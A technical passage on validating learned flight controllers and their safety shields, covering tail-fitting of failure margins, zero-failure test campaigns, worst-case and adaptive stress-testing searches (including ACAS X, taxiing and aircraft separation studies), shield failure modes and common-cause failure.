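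The bell curve had badly underestimated the extremes. In places, the largest attitude error was more than twice the 95th percentile. Hanson and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the errors are highly nonlinear responses of a closed control loop. Errors under a learned controller are also highly nonlinear, usually more so.

They changed to a method that ignores the bulk of the data and fits only the tail. The analyst picks a high threshold u that, say, 5 per cent of the values exceed, and fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. The probability of a value more than y above the threshold is then:

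P(value > u + y) = 0.05 · (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ determines how quickly the tail shrinks, and the shape ξ determines its form. The tail is long and heavy if ξ is positive, decays exponentially if ξ is zero, and stops at a finite value if ξ is negative. A threshold that is too low lets ordinary flights distort the fit, while one that is too high leaves too few points. For Ares I, the most extreme 100 of 2,000 flights were enough.

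Even so, fitting ξ separately at each altitude gave triggers with large spikes, so the engineers fixed ξ at zero. Where one or two flights lay far beyond the rest, the fitted trigger was sometimes below a value that had occurred in simulation. The engineers therefore required each trigger to be a minimum distance above the worst simulated value, and they chose that distance by judgement.

In the running example, where the true failure probability is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, different fits to the same 2,000 flights can give estimates that are too low or too high. The failure margins have a mean of about 4.07 and a standard deviation of about 0.61. A bell curve with those values reaches zero 6.7 standard deviations below its mean and gives a failure probability of about 10⁻¹¹, which is more than 100,000 times too low. Z follows a bell curve, but the margin is the smaller of two clearances and has a longer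 lower tail. An exponential fit to the lowest 5 per cent of margins gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 20 times too high. If the tester also fits ξ to those 100 values, sampling noise alone can move the estimate from about 10⁻⁵ to exactly zero.

The example is also easier than reality, because its margin shrinks steadily as conditions get worse. A network whose command changes abruptly in some rare situation may show large margins right up to that point, in which case no curve fitted to the earlier flights will predict the failure.

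Tail fitting is easiest to defend when the same physical process produces both ordinary and extreme results, and when there is independent evidence about the simulator. Automatic landing nearly meets these conditions. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), part of the European aviation regulator's certification rules, sets the acceptable probability of an aircraft touching down with its outer landing gear more than 21 metres from the centreline of a standard runway at one in a million. The acceptable probability rises to one in 100,000 when one variable, such as the aircraft's weight, is fixed at its most adverse value. According to *Flight Technical Error Evaluations for GBAS* (2018), certification teams usually obtain the touchdown points from Monte Carlo simulation and fit a bell curve to them.

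EASA also expects real landings, typically about 100, to validate the simulation by showing that the simulated aircraft touches down where the real one does. On their own, 100 landings without an exceedance would support only the claim that the exceedance rate is below 2.3 per cent.

A tester using a fitted tail for a learned controller can at least repeat the fit with new seeds and several thresholds, and check its prediction against a larger campaign. If a fit to 2,000 flights predicts that one flight in 100,000 will have a margin below 0.6, then about ten flights in a million should have a margin that low. The tester can discard the curve if the larger campaign disagrees with it, but even if they agree, the curve may not hold at one in a million.

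### What rare failures cost

Without a fitted curve, the tester has to run enough flights. In the running example, a campaign of 2,000 flights has a 99.7 per cent chance of producing no failures. If it produces none, the zero-failure rule supports a failure rate below 0.115 per cent, a bound almost 900 times the true rate. Even when run correctly, the campaign can't distinguish this pair from one that fails hundreds of times as often.

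Supporting a failure-rate limit of one in a million at 90 per cent confidence takes 2.3 million flights without a failure. The pair in the example fails slightly more often than the limit allows, so the test should reject it. It will fail three times on average in 2.3 million flights, but about 5 per cent of the time it will have no failures and pass. Consumer risk is 10 per cent for a design exactly at the limit and lower for anything worse.

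Measuring the failure rate takes many more flights than showing that it is below a limit. The standard error of the estimate k/N, relative to p, is approximately:

relative error = 1 / √(N·p)

The expected number of failures is N·p, so a relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures, or about 77 million flights in the running example. Ouellette gives a looser rule of about 10/p samples for a good estimate, or 7.7 million flights in the running example. This corresponds to ten expected failures and a relative error of 32 per cent.

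Ouellette could run 2,000 simulated landings and wanted to study events with a probability of around one in 100,000, such as the X-59 bouncing back into the air after touchdown. Plain sampling would have needed hundreds of thousands of landings to find them, so the study used importance sampling, which makes failures common in the sample and then corrects for their overrepresentation.

How long a campaign takes depends on the simulator. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) reports that a simple test environment tested a control algorithm already in service at 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that speed, one core would finish 2.3 million cases in two hours and 77 million in under three days. A whole flight with thousands of control steps will usually take longer. At one second per flight, 2.3 million flights take one core 27 days, and 77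 million take almost two and a half years. Since the flights are independent, running them on a thousand cores takes a thousandth of the time.

For a failure rate of one in a billion, the rule requires 2.3 billion flights without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) made the classic case that nobody can run this many tests. They considered a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, or about once every ten billion hours on average. One copy running in real time would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail once, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. They saw little hope in testing faster than real time, because a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs per second and its designers tend to use its full capacity.

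Part of this argument doesn't apply to a small network in a simplified simulator. At one second per flight, a thousand cores would complete 2.3 billion flights in about a month. At ten minutes per flight, which is more realistic for a detailed simulator, they would need 44 years. But even the faster campaign would only bound the failure rate in the simulator. If the simulator omits a mechanism that crashes one real flight in ten million, all 2.3 billion simulated flights can succeed while the real failure rate is 100 times the bound.

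### What the count assumes

The binomial formula contains only N, k and p, so it does not account for a wrong disturbance model or a mechanism missing from the simulator. In the running example, 77 million flights reduce the sampling error to about 10 per cent, but if the true standard deviation of Z were 1.1, the answer would still be wrong by a factor of eight. Once the sampling error is smaller than the plausible error in the disturbance model, the tester gains more from better wind or sensor data than from more simulation.

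The formula also assumes that the flights are independent. A common mistake that breaks this assumption is starting many computers with the same random seed. If 1,000 computers each run 2,300 flights from one seed, the log will contain 2.3 million flights, but only 2,300 of them are different, and they support a failure rate of one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. Comparing the disturbances drawn on different computers reveals the error immediately.

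Moments within one flight are not independent trials either, because a controller in difficulty at one step is probably still in difficulty at the next. Hanson and colleagues allowed for this when they set triggers along the whole ascent, by estimating how far the rocket had to climb before its attitude errors lost most of their correlation with earlier ones. If that distance is 2,000 feet, for example, an ascent through 200,000 feet has about 100 separate opportunities for a false alarm, so each must have a probability of 10⁻⁸ to keep the total at one in a million. A tester estimating the failure rate per flight avoids the problem by counting each flight once, however many times it breaks a limit.

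All N flights must test the same controller and shield. Retraining the network or changing the threshold at which the shield intervenes creates a new design with its own unknown failure rate. For safety-critical software in general, Littlewood and Wright describe a test as a set number of cases that the program must complete without failure. If the program fails, the test ends, engineers remove the fault, and the tester must decide how many cases the next test needs.

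This assumption is particularly easy to violate with learned controllers, because training produces many versions of a network and someone has to choose among them. Suppose ten versions all have a failure rate exactly at the limit, and each goes through its own zero-failure test with a consumer risk of 10 per cent. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. That is the consumer risk for a team that runs all ten tests and submits a version that passed, rather than the 10 per cent stated in its paperwork. The team can avoid this by choosing one version first and then testing it on newly drawn disturbances.

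## Searching for the disturbances that cause failure

In the running example, a Monte Carlo campaign needs about 770,000 simulated flights, on average, to produce one failure. It draws the disturbances for each flight without regard to earlier results, so even a flight that almost failed has no effect on what the campaign tries next. A worst-case search does use earlier results. The algorithm chooses a sequence of disturbances W, runs the simulated flight, reads the failure margin m(W), and uses the margins so far to choose the next sequence. In its simplest form, it tries to solve

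minimise m(W) over all permitted W

and stops when the margin reaches zero or the computing time runs out.

The tester decides which disturbances the search can use, and a careless choice makes the result useless. In the running example, the margin keeps falling as Z moves away from the middle of its range, so a search with limits of −10 and 10 returns Z = 10, which no real flight will meet. The tester can set tighter limits or search for the most likely failure instead of the most severe one.

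### Choosing a search algorithm

Local optimisation makes small changes to one sequence of disturbances and keeps those that lower the margin. It is fastest when the simulator supplies gradients, the rates at which the margin changes with each disturbance, because the search can then adjust hundreds of disturbances at once. Most flight simulators do not supply them. A tester can estimate a gradient by changing one disturbance at a time, but each estimate would take 287 simulated flights for the X-43A's 286 quantities. Corso and colleagues also warn that the robustness of a temporal logic formula may not be smooth, in which case the gradient can jump between neighbouring points.

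The result of a local search depends on its starting point. In the running example, the margin peaks at Z = −0.125 and falls steadily on both sides. A search that starts at a higher Z than this ends at Z = 4.75, where the shield switches too late, and one that starts at a lower Z ends at Z = −5.0, where the backup controller saturates. Ten searches from random starting points have a 99.7 per cent chance of finding both failure modes. Real problems are harder because the margin may have many dips that never reach zero, and a local search that enters one stops at a near miss.

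Simulated annealing can escape local minima of the margin. It makes a random change to the disturbance sequence and always accepts it if the margin falls. If the margin rises by Δ, it accepts the change with probability exp(−βΔ). A rise of 0.5 has a 61 per cent chance of acceptance with β = 1 and less than 1 per cent with β = 10, so raising β during the run lets the search explore widely at first and accept fewer rises later. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of sequences, combine those with low margins and alter the results at random. Both methods need only the margin from each flight, so they work with simulators that provide no other information. They struggle with long flights because they treat every disturbance at every time step as a separate dimension, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the flight.

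Bayesian optimisation suits simulations that take minutes or hours each. After every flight it fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the margin for untried disturbances and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The next flight tests the disturbances for which the predicted margin minus some multiple of the uncertainty is lowest, either because they look dangerous or because the search has barely explored that region. Guo, Brittain and Wei used this method in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* to find speed limits under which a learned system let the most aircraft come too close together. The search jumped around the range of speeds for about ten rounds, then concentrated on a small part of it. The method works best with a handful of disturbances, because a model fitted to a few dozen flights cannot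 describe how the margin depends on hundreds of disturbances.

Tree search and trained adversaries build the sequence of disturbances one step at a time. A tree search stores the partial sequences it has tried, returns to the promising ones and varies what follows. A trained adversary is a second neural network, trained by reinforcement learning to make the controller fail, that observes the simulation and outputs the next disturbance. Because it responds to the current state, it can handle long flights and starting conditions it has not seen. Corso and colleagues caution that such training can take many simulations and be brittle.

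The following table is a rough guide to the choice.

| Method | Suitable number of disturbances | Simulated flights needed | What the simulator must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation with gradients | Hundreds or more | Few per starting point | Derivatives of the margin |
| Simulated annealing, evolutionary algorithms | Tens, sometimes hundreds | Thousands | The margin of each flight |
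| Bayesian optimisation | Up to about a dozen | Tens to hundreds | The margin of each flight |
| Tree search | A few per step, over many steps | Thousands | Exact replay or saved states |
| Trained adversary | A few per step, over long flights | Thousands to millions | Control at every step, usually with a view of the state |

### Worst-case analysis of flight control laws

Engineers searched for worst cases well before anyone flew a neural network. To clear a conventional flight control law, they have to show that it meets its criteria for every combination of uncertain quantities. They can use an optimiser to find the worst combination instead of checking each one. If the control law meets its criteria there, they don't need to test the milder combinations. This reasoning holds only if the optimiser has found the actual worst case.

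*Counter Optimization-Based Testing of Flight Envelope Protections*, a 2022 EuroGNC conference paper by Braun, Steffensen and colleagues, traces how the practice grew. Engineers first optimised fixed parameters and later added pilot inputs that vary over time, which multiplied the number of variables. They kept the problem manageable by using linear models of the aircraft. But newer control laws are nonlinear, especially the protections that stop a pilot from overstressing the aircraft, and tests on a linear model may not reveal how they fail.

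An adversary was trained against the full nonlinear simulation of an aerobatic turboprop. The protection should hold the load factor, which is lift as a multiple of weight, to 7.0, and the ultimate load factor was 10.5. Every half second for eight seconds, the adversary chose one of three stick positions and raised, lowered or kept a vertical gust of up to 10 metres per second. Nine choices at each of 16 steps give about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ possible sequences, far too many to try, so the adversary used deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each choice.

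The designers of the control law had already guessed that the worst case would be a dive to gain speed, a sharp pull, and a gust from below as the load factor reached 7.0. This sequence produced a load factor of 9.3. The adversary also dived and pulled, but it reached 9.6 by first applying a gust from above and reversing it when the load factor peaked, a timing the designers had missed. Braun and colleagues believe that the first gust made the control law build up a correction that then added to the load.

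The search found the best sequence in simulated flight 1,587 of 3,250. Braun and colleagues say the result depended heavily on how they tuned the training and may not be the true worst case. The figure of 9.6 is therefore a lower bound on the worst load factor, which shows that the aircraft can exceed 7.0 but leaves open whether it can reach 10.5.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing adds the disturbance model to the search, so that it looks for the likeliest failure. The fullest account comes from Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, who developed the method for aircraft collision avoidance. They write the search as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem, which has four parts:

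- The **state** s is everything in the simulator at one moment, including the vehicle, its surroundings, and the internal state of the controller and shield.
- The **action** x is the disturbance for the next time step.
- The **transition** is one step of the simulator, in which the controller and shield respond as they would in flight.
- The **reward** is the score for each step, and the search tries to maximise its total.

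The state must contain whatever affects the probability of the next disturbance. If gusts are correlated over time, for example, the state has to include the current wind.

The reward is

R = log p(x | s) at each step before the end

R = R_E if the flight ends in failure

R = −d if the flight ends without failure

Here p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s, R_E is a non-negative constant, and d is the miss distance, which measures how close the flight came to failing. The formula uses the logarithm because reinforcement learning maximises a sum, while the probability of a sequence is a product. The sum of the logarithms equals the logarithm of the product, so the sequence with the largest sum is also the most likely.

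If gusts follow a bell curve, a gust of w standard deviations lowers the total log-likelihood by w²/2. One gust of 4 standard deviations lowers it by 8, and three gusts of 2 standard deviations lower it by 6 altogether. If either case would crash the aircraft, the search ranks the three moderate gusts higher because they are e², or about seven, times as likely.

Before the search has found any failure, the term −d guides it by scoring near misses above uneventful flights. This distance penalty must be large enough to outweigh the penalty for unlikely disturbances. If a failure loses 6 points for being unlikely and a calm flight loses only 5 for its miss distance, the calm flight scores higher and the search learns to avoid failures. The taxiing study described below adds a large fixed penalty for ending without failure and multiplies the distance by a large number. The distance no longer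 counts once a flight fails. Lee and colleagues treat all failures as equally bad and use the remaining search effort to find more likely ones.

### Tree search and control through the random seed

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise this reward. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, in which each simulated flight goes through four stages:

1. Starting from the initial state, follow the tree of disturbances tried so far. At each point, either add a new disturbance or repeat an old one.
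2. To repeat an old one, choose the disturbance with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average total reward that followed it, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the search has chosen this disturbance, and c sets how much to favour rarely tried options.
3. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the flight with random disturbances.
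4. Update Q for every choice on the path, and save the whole sequence if it is the best so far.

A gust can take infinitely many values. If the search tried a new one every time it reached a given point in a flight, it would never repeat any of them and could not learn which were promising. Progressive widening prevents this by allowing a new disturbance only while the number already tried at that point is below k·Nᵅ, where N is the number of times the search has reached it. With the collision avoidance study's values of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the search tries about 25 different first steps in its first 100 flights and about 320 in 2,000. Over those 2,000 flights, it tries each first step about six times on average.

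The collision avoidance software was a compiled program whose state was hidden, as it is in many other simulators. Lee and colleagues therefore had the search choose a random seed at each step instead of a disturbance. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model, then returns the disturbance's likelihood, the miss distance and whether the flight has failed. Because the same seeds always produce the same flight, the list of seeds serves as the state, and the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there.

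Seed control is well suited to finding failures caused by disturbances that build up over many steps, but not failures that need one extreme gust, which the search would still have to draw by luck. In the running example, if a flight has a single disturbance Z, each new seed is just another random draw, so the search is no faster than a Monte Carlo campaign. Suppose instead that Z is the sum of 50 independent gusts divided by √50. Reaching Z = 4.75 then requires gusts that average only 0.67 standard deviations, and one seed in four gives a gust at least that strong. A random campaign almost never draws 50 such gusts in a row, but a search can select them one at a time.

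In the later study *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) tested a ship's collision avoidance system in a simulator built from black-box components. They trained an adversary to steer several other ships at once. It used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier observations and so can partly make up for hidden states. They report that the adversary worked across different traffic situations and that they could make it effective against another version of the collision avoidance system. Reusing an adversary this way would be valuable for testing learned flight controllers, which change with every round of training. A tree search has to start again for each version.

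### Results for the ACAS X collision avoidance system

Adaptive stress testing is best known for its use in the 2010s on prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that an optimisation algorithm computed a large table of costs in advance, and that the system gives the instruction with the lowest cost. ACAS X is not a neural network, but it poses a similar problem for testers because no engineer wrote its decisions as rules.

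Lee and colleagues let the search control how the pilots flew when no instruction was in force, using a statistical model learned from radar data. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after later ones. So the search could not find failures caused by bad sensor data or disobedient pilots.

The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 simulations per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 simulations per encounter. Monte Carlo sampling of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

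The 18 per cent is not a failure rate, because the encounters began with aircraft in positions likely to bring them close and the search then chose the most harmful manoeuvres it could find. For comparison, a Monte Carlo study of nearly six million encounters estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1.7 in 10,000 for a later prototype.

In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. In one, an aircraft was told to climb, but by the time its pilot responded it was below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three ended up with the same climb rate, so they drew closer without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem, which arises from coordinating three aircraft in pairs. The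 search found it independently, which is good evidence that it can find real design flaws.

Lee and colleagues also used the method to compare ACAS X with TCAS. They ran a simulator of each system with the same seeds and rewarded the search for finding failures that occurred in only one. They kept the ten best sequences from each of 2,700 starting situations. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these 27,000 sequences, and the 28 came from 10 situations. When the search instead looked for failures of TCAS alone, it found 39, from 22 situations. The higher count for TCAS agrees with Monte Carlo studies that found ACAS X safer, but the ratio of 39 to 28 depends on the search and does not measure relative risk. A team that retrains a learned controller could use the same design to look for flights in which the new version fails and the old one does not.

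The results went to the ACAS X developers and contributed to the certification case. In their review, Katz and colleagues describe adaptive stress testing as a way to find weaknesses, alongside Monte Carlo estimation, formal methods and flight tests. They also note the method's later use on flight management systems, autonomous driving and large language models.

### Flight planning, taxiing and aircraft separation

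A flight management system turns a list of waypoints into a path for the autopilot. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested the component that computes this path in a commercial system under development. The search chose 12 waypoints and the winds at each. A turn counted as a failure if its stated length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius.

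| Method, 5,000 runs each | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from the navigation database | 0 | None |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 5 | Run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | Run 61 |

The developers' usual practice of testing routes from the navigation database found no failures. The cross-entropy method gradually shifts the sampling distribution towards failures. Adaptive stress testing was the first to find a failure, but it was only about twice as fast as Monte Carlo sampling. Most of its lead in total failures found came after about run 500, when it began to repeat failures it had already found.

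*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* tested a network that steered a simulated Cessna along a taxiway using a wing-mounted camera. Once a second, the network received an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image. In 400 ordinary runs from random starting positions, the aircraft stayed within about a metre of the centreline after 20 seconds.

The search would be too large if the adversary had to set all 128 pixels, so the testers let it choose only whether to push the steering left or right and δ, the largest change allowed to any pixel. Marabou, a program for verifying neural networks, then found the pixel changes within that limit that pushed the steering furthest in that direction. This requires access to the network's parameters, which a team testing its own controller will have.

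With pixel values from 0 to 1, the search failed to push the aircraft 10 metres off the centreline when δ was at most 0.027, and succeeded at 0.028. At 0.035, the search found that the disturbances had to steer the aircraft right and then sharply left, because steady pressure to the left was not enough. Replaying this sequence from different starting points showed that the aircraft left the taxiway only if it crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. An engineer can act on this explanation by adding a second camera or training images of the gaps.

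The same study compared two search algorithms, tree search and deep Q-learning. Tree search took 1 to 6 hours from one starting position. Deep Q-learning took 24 to 36 hours but produced an adversary that worked from any starting position. Deep Q-learning also performed better when the adversary could choose among more values of δ.

In 2023, Guo and colleagues tested a network trained by reinforcement learning to keep airliners apart on two crossing routes by changing their speeds. Each simulation had 30 aircraft. The testers took control of some of them and trained an adversary that could make them slow down, hold speed or speed up every 12 seconds. With one hostile aircraft, an average of 2.02 aircraft per simulation came into conflict, compared with 1.20 when the hostile aircraft acted at random. With two, the figures were 3.89 and 2.12. With five, they were 5.30 and 5.20, so training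 the adversary gave almost no advantage once there were enough hostile aircraft to cause conflicts by chance.

In a separate test, every aircraft followed the learned system and Bayesian optimisation varied only the speed limits. The worst minimum speed it found put 1.60 aircraft in conflict per simulation, compared with 1.00 for random choices. When it varied the minimum and maximum speeds together, the figures were 5.40 and 2.60. A combined search over the minimum speed, the number of hostile aircraft and their actions reached 7.00, compared with 4.80 for random choices, though it repeatedly got stuck in local optima. The reward in these searches contained no likelihood term, so the results show that the system can fail, but not which failures to expect in service.

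### How searches go wrong

**Implausible disturbances.** In several of the ACAS X failures, an aircraft that was flying level suddenly accelerated towards another just as they passed. Lee and colleagues judged this even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the earlier traffic warnings that make pilots more careful. A likelihood term removes implausible failures only to the extent that the disturbance model estimates their probability correctly. Testers can also forbid or penalise implausible behaviour directly. Braun and colleagues deducted reward when the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed, and Sitorus and colleagues penalised abrupt changes of course by the hostile ships. But a rule that excludes everything a pilot would not normally do may also exclude the actions of a frightened pilot.

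Moss and colleagues found 4,394 failures, but many came from the same waypoint appearing twice in a row, and others differed only slightly from one another. There were therefore fewer distinct defects than failures. A tester should group failures by cause before reporting a number. To find other causes, the tester can exclude the region around a known failure and search again, or penalize sequences that resemble earlier ones.

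In the running example, a search directly over Z for the most likely failure returns Z = 4.75, where the switch happens late. The density there is 3.4 times the density at Z = −5.0, where the backup controller saturates, so the search will not report that second failure however long it runs. If engineers fixed only the late switching, the pair would still fail about once in 3.5 million flights. The ten local searches described earlier would have found both failure modes, provided the tester kept every result instead of only the best.

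A badly shaped reward can steer a search toward the wrong flights. For ACAS X, the miss distance was the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Two aircraft 110 feet apart, one directly above the other, have narrowly avoided a near mid-air collision, but two aircraft 490 feet apart at the same altitude are in one. The margin defined earlier, the larger of the horizontal and vertical clearances, is 10 feet in the first case and −10 feet in the second.

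Moss and colleagues changed the reward so that severe failures would score higher. A flight without a failure scores log p − d, and a flight with one scores 100 times that, where d is now negative for failures. Suppose log p is −200. A severe failure with d = −1,000 scores 80,000, but a failure that barely crosses the threshold, with d = 0, scores −20,000, far below the −201 of a near miss with d = 1. The formula therefore steers the search away from mild failures. This did little harm here because the failures it found were mostly severe, but a controller whose only failures were mild could have looked safe. A tester can catch such errors by computing the reward by hand for a calm flight, a near miss, a mild failure and a severe one, and checking that the scores fall in the intended order.

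A search will exploit any error in the simulation that raises its reward. Braun and colleagues' simulation ended after eight seconds, so the adversary could have dived until just below maximum speed and pulled up at the last moment, leaving the aircraft to exceed its speed limit after the simulation ended. They foresaw this and deducted reward if any speed protection or warning was still active at the end. In one of the ACAS X failures, it was unclear whether real aircraft could have reached the starting positions.

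Some flaws are numerical. The ACAS X simulator, for example, advanced in one-second steps with the simplest method of integration. If a failure disappears when the tester halves the time step, it probably comes from numerical error. Other cases require judgement. The same waypoint may appear twice in a flight plan because the random generator was poorly written, but a person could also type it twice, so the developers have to decide whether the software should handle it.

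Lee and colleagues report densities for their failures that range from about 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴. A density can rank two sequences under the same model, but it is not the probability that either will occur. In the running example, the density at Z = 4.75 is 5.0 × 10⁻⁶, about five times the probability of the whole failure mode. Measuring Z in different units would change the density without changing the risk. Densities of flights with different numbers of steps are not directly comparable, because each step multiplies the density by another factor.

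### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds no failure, either none exists within the permitted disturbances or the algorithm missed it. Lee and colleagues give both explanations for the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which they found no near mid-air collision.

In the taxiing study, a weaker search algorithm missed a failure that a stronger one found. With δ at 0.035, the tree search using Marabou drove the aircraft off the taxiway. When the testers replaced Marabou with 5,000 random pixel changes at each step and kept the most harmful one, the search took about as long, but the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres from the centreline. Anyone who had run only the random search would have wrongly concluded that the network tolerates changes of that size.

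A search may find a failure but miss the most likely one. When the adversary in that study could choose only the strongest push in either direction, the tree search found a failure with a log-likelihood of −148. With six options, including those two, it found one with a log-likelihood of −250. The more likely failure was still available, but the search had more options to explore and did not find it. "The most likely failure" in a test report therefore means the most likely one that the search found.

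If a Monte Carlo campaign finds no failures, the zero-failure rule still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The rule does not apply to a worst-case search of the same size, because the search's flights are not independent draws from the disturbance model.

The tester can measure how well the search works by planting a failure. If the shield normally intervenes in time, the tester can delay it in a copy of the system just enough to create a rare failure, then search that copy with the same settings and budget. If the search misses the planted failure in 10 of 20 attempts, finding nothing in the real system is little evidence that no failures exist. If the search finds it every time, finding nothing in the real system is some evidence, but only about failures roughly as hard to find as the planted one.

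## Testing the safety shield with and without the controller

Testing the controller and shield together reveals little about the shield, because the shield rarely has to act when the controller is good. If the controller alone would fail once in 1,000 flights, the shield has to prevent a failure in only about two of 2,000 simulated flights, and the rest would succeed even if the shield did nothing.

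Hobbs, Mote and colleagues argue that engineers need not repeat a shield's verification when they change the controller, since the shield has to work whatever commands it receives. A team that retrains its network every few weeks can therefore keep the evidence from separate tests of the shield, provided that evidence never depended on how the old network behaved.

### How shields fail

The spacecraft in the first section approaches an object at distance d with speed v. Its maximum acceleration is 1, and its shield keeps h = 2d − v² at or above zero. Suppose a worn thruster delivers only 90 per cent of its rated force. The formula assumes the full force, so at distance 2 and speed 2, where h is zero, the shield applies full braking too late. The craft needs a distance of 2.22 to stop and hits the object at a speed of 0.63. Engineers can add a buffer by assuming a maximum acceleration of 0.8,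 which changes the formula to h = 1.6d − v². The craft then stops in time, but the shield limits its speed to 1.79 at distance 2 on every approach, even when the thrusters deliver their full force.

A sensor error can affect the controller and the shield together. If the range sensor overstates distance by 10 per cent, the shield permits a speed of 2.1 at distance 2, where the craft can stop in time only from a speed of 2 or less. The controller receives the same reading and approaches faster than it should. A reading of 2.2 instead of 2 passes the common checks, which look for "heartbeat" signals showing that a component is still running and reject values outside a plausible range.

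When a check finds a fault, the shield needs a rule for how to respond. The F-16's Auto GCAS must not start a rescue if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because bad navigation data might make it roll the aircraft inverted and pull towards the ground. This rule stops the shield from causing a crash but leaves the aircraft unprotected.

The shield may also switch in time, but to a backup controller that cannot recover, as happens in the running example when Z falls below −5.0. Every backup works only under certain conditions. Auto GCAS, for instance, must not begin its manoeuvre when the aircraft is too slow or meets the airflow at too steep an angle. A learned controller could bring an aircraft into such a state high above the ground, where a shield that monitors only the distance to terrain would not detect the danger.

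When a shield enforces several limits, there may be no command that satisfies them all. If one limit demands braking of at least 0.6 and another permits at most 0.4, the filter's optimisation problem has no solution, even though the vehicle could meet either limit alone. The software then needs an order of priority. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe a network of separate shields that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. To avoid the ground, it might climb and cross a geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not leave. A single integrated shield could choose a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

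If a shield returns control as soon as the vehicle is safe, it may have to take over again moments later because the controller that caused the problem is flying the vehicle again. Designers can prevent this rapid switching with a latch, which keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as the end of a fixed delay or a human operator's approval. However, the latch may hold too long and delay the mission, or it may never release.

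Needless intervention can ruin a mission, and if people can switch the shield off, it may lead them to do so. One pilot told researchers that a single false rescue by Auto GCAS would probably make pilots turn it off. Its developers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study of what counts as interference, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers decided that a rescue was acceptable if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A learned controller has no sense of comfort to measure, so its testers must choose a comparable threshold.

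### Why failure rates do not simply multiply

Suppose the controller alone fails in 1 flight in 1,000, and in separate tests the shield misses 1 dangerous situation in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one failure in a million flights. This estimate is correct only if the two failures are independent, meaning that the conditions that make the controller fail do not make the shield more likely to miss a danger.

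Now suppose that 1 per cent of the controller's failures come from a sensor fault that also blinds the shield. In a million flights the controller fails 1,000 times. The shared fault causes 10 of these failures, and the shield misses all 10. It misses about one of the other 990. The pair therefore fails about 11 times in a million flights, 11 times as often as the multiplication suggests. In symbols:

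P(failure) = P(controller fails) · [s + (1 − s) · m]

= 0.001 · [0.01 + 0.99 · 0.001] ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Here s is the share of controller failures whose cause also disables the shield, and m is the shield's miss rate in the remaining cases. Making m ten times smaller only lowers the result from 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. Adding a second shield that used the same sensor would help no more than that, but giving the shield its own sensor would reduce s.

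Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it is not limited to sensors. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern is software faults that every identical copy shares. The established defence is to use different designs.

For a learned controller, the shared cause of failure may be the simulator. If engineers use the same wrong drag figure to train the network, tune the backup and build the shield's prediction model, all three can fail together, and testing in that simulator will not reveal the error. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about learned models that predict the results of actions. A model used to evaluate a system provides good evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of that system.

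To show with 90 per cent confidence that s is below 1 per cent, the tester needs to observe about 230 controller failures without any of them disabling the shield. At one failure per 1,000 flights, collecting them takes about 230,000 simulated flights of the controller alone. The tester can save the disturbances from the 230 failures and rerun only those flights whenever engineers change the shield. The failures must come from random sampling, not from a worst-case search.

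The formula also leaves out failures that the shield causes on flights the controller would have completed safely. One such failure per million flights would double the total in the independent case. Rerunning the flights where the controller failed cannot reveal these failures, so the tester also has to run ordinary flights with the shield.

### Four test arrangements

The tester can run the arrangements below in order, starting with the controller on its own.

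| Arrangement | What it reveals | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | How often the shield will have to act, and in which states | Violations, and the states that led to them |
| Shield alone, driven by an adversary | Whether the shield works whatever the controller commands | Violations, steps with no permitted command, longest computation time |
| Controller and shield | How the two affect each other and the mission | Missed and needless interventions, time under the shield's control, mission success |
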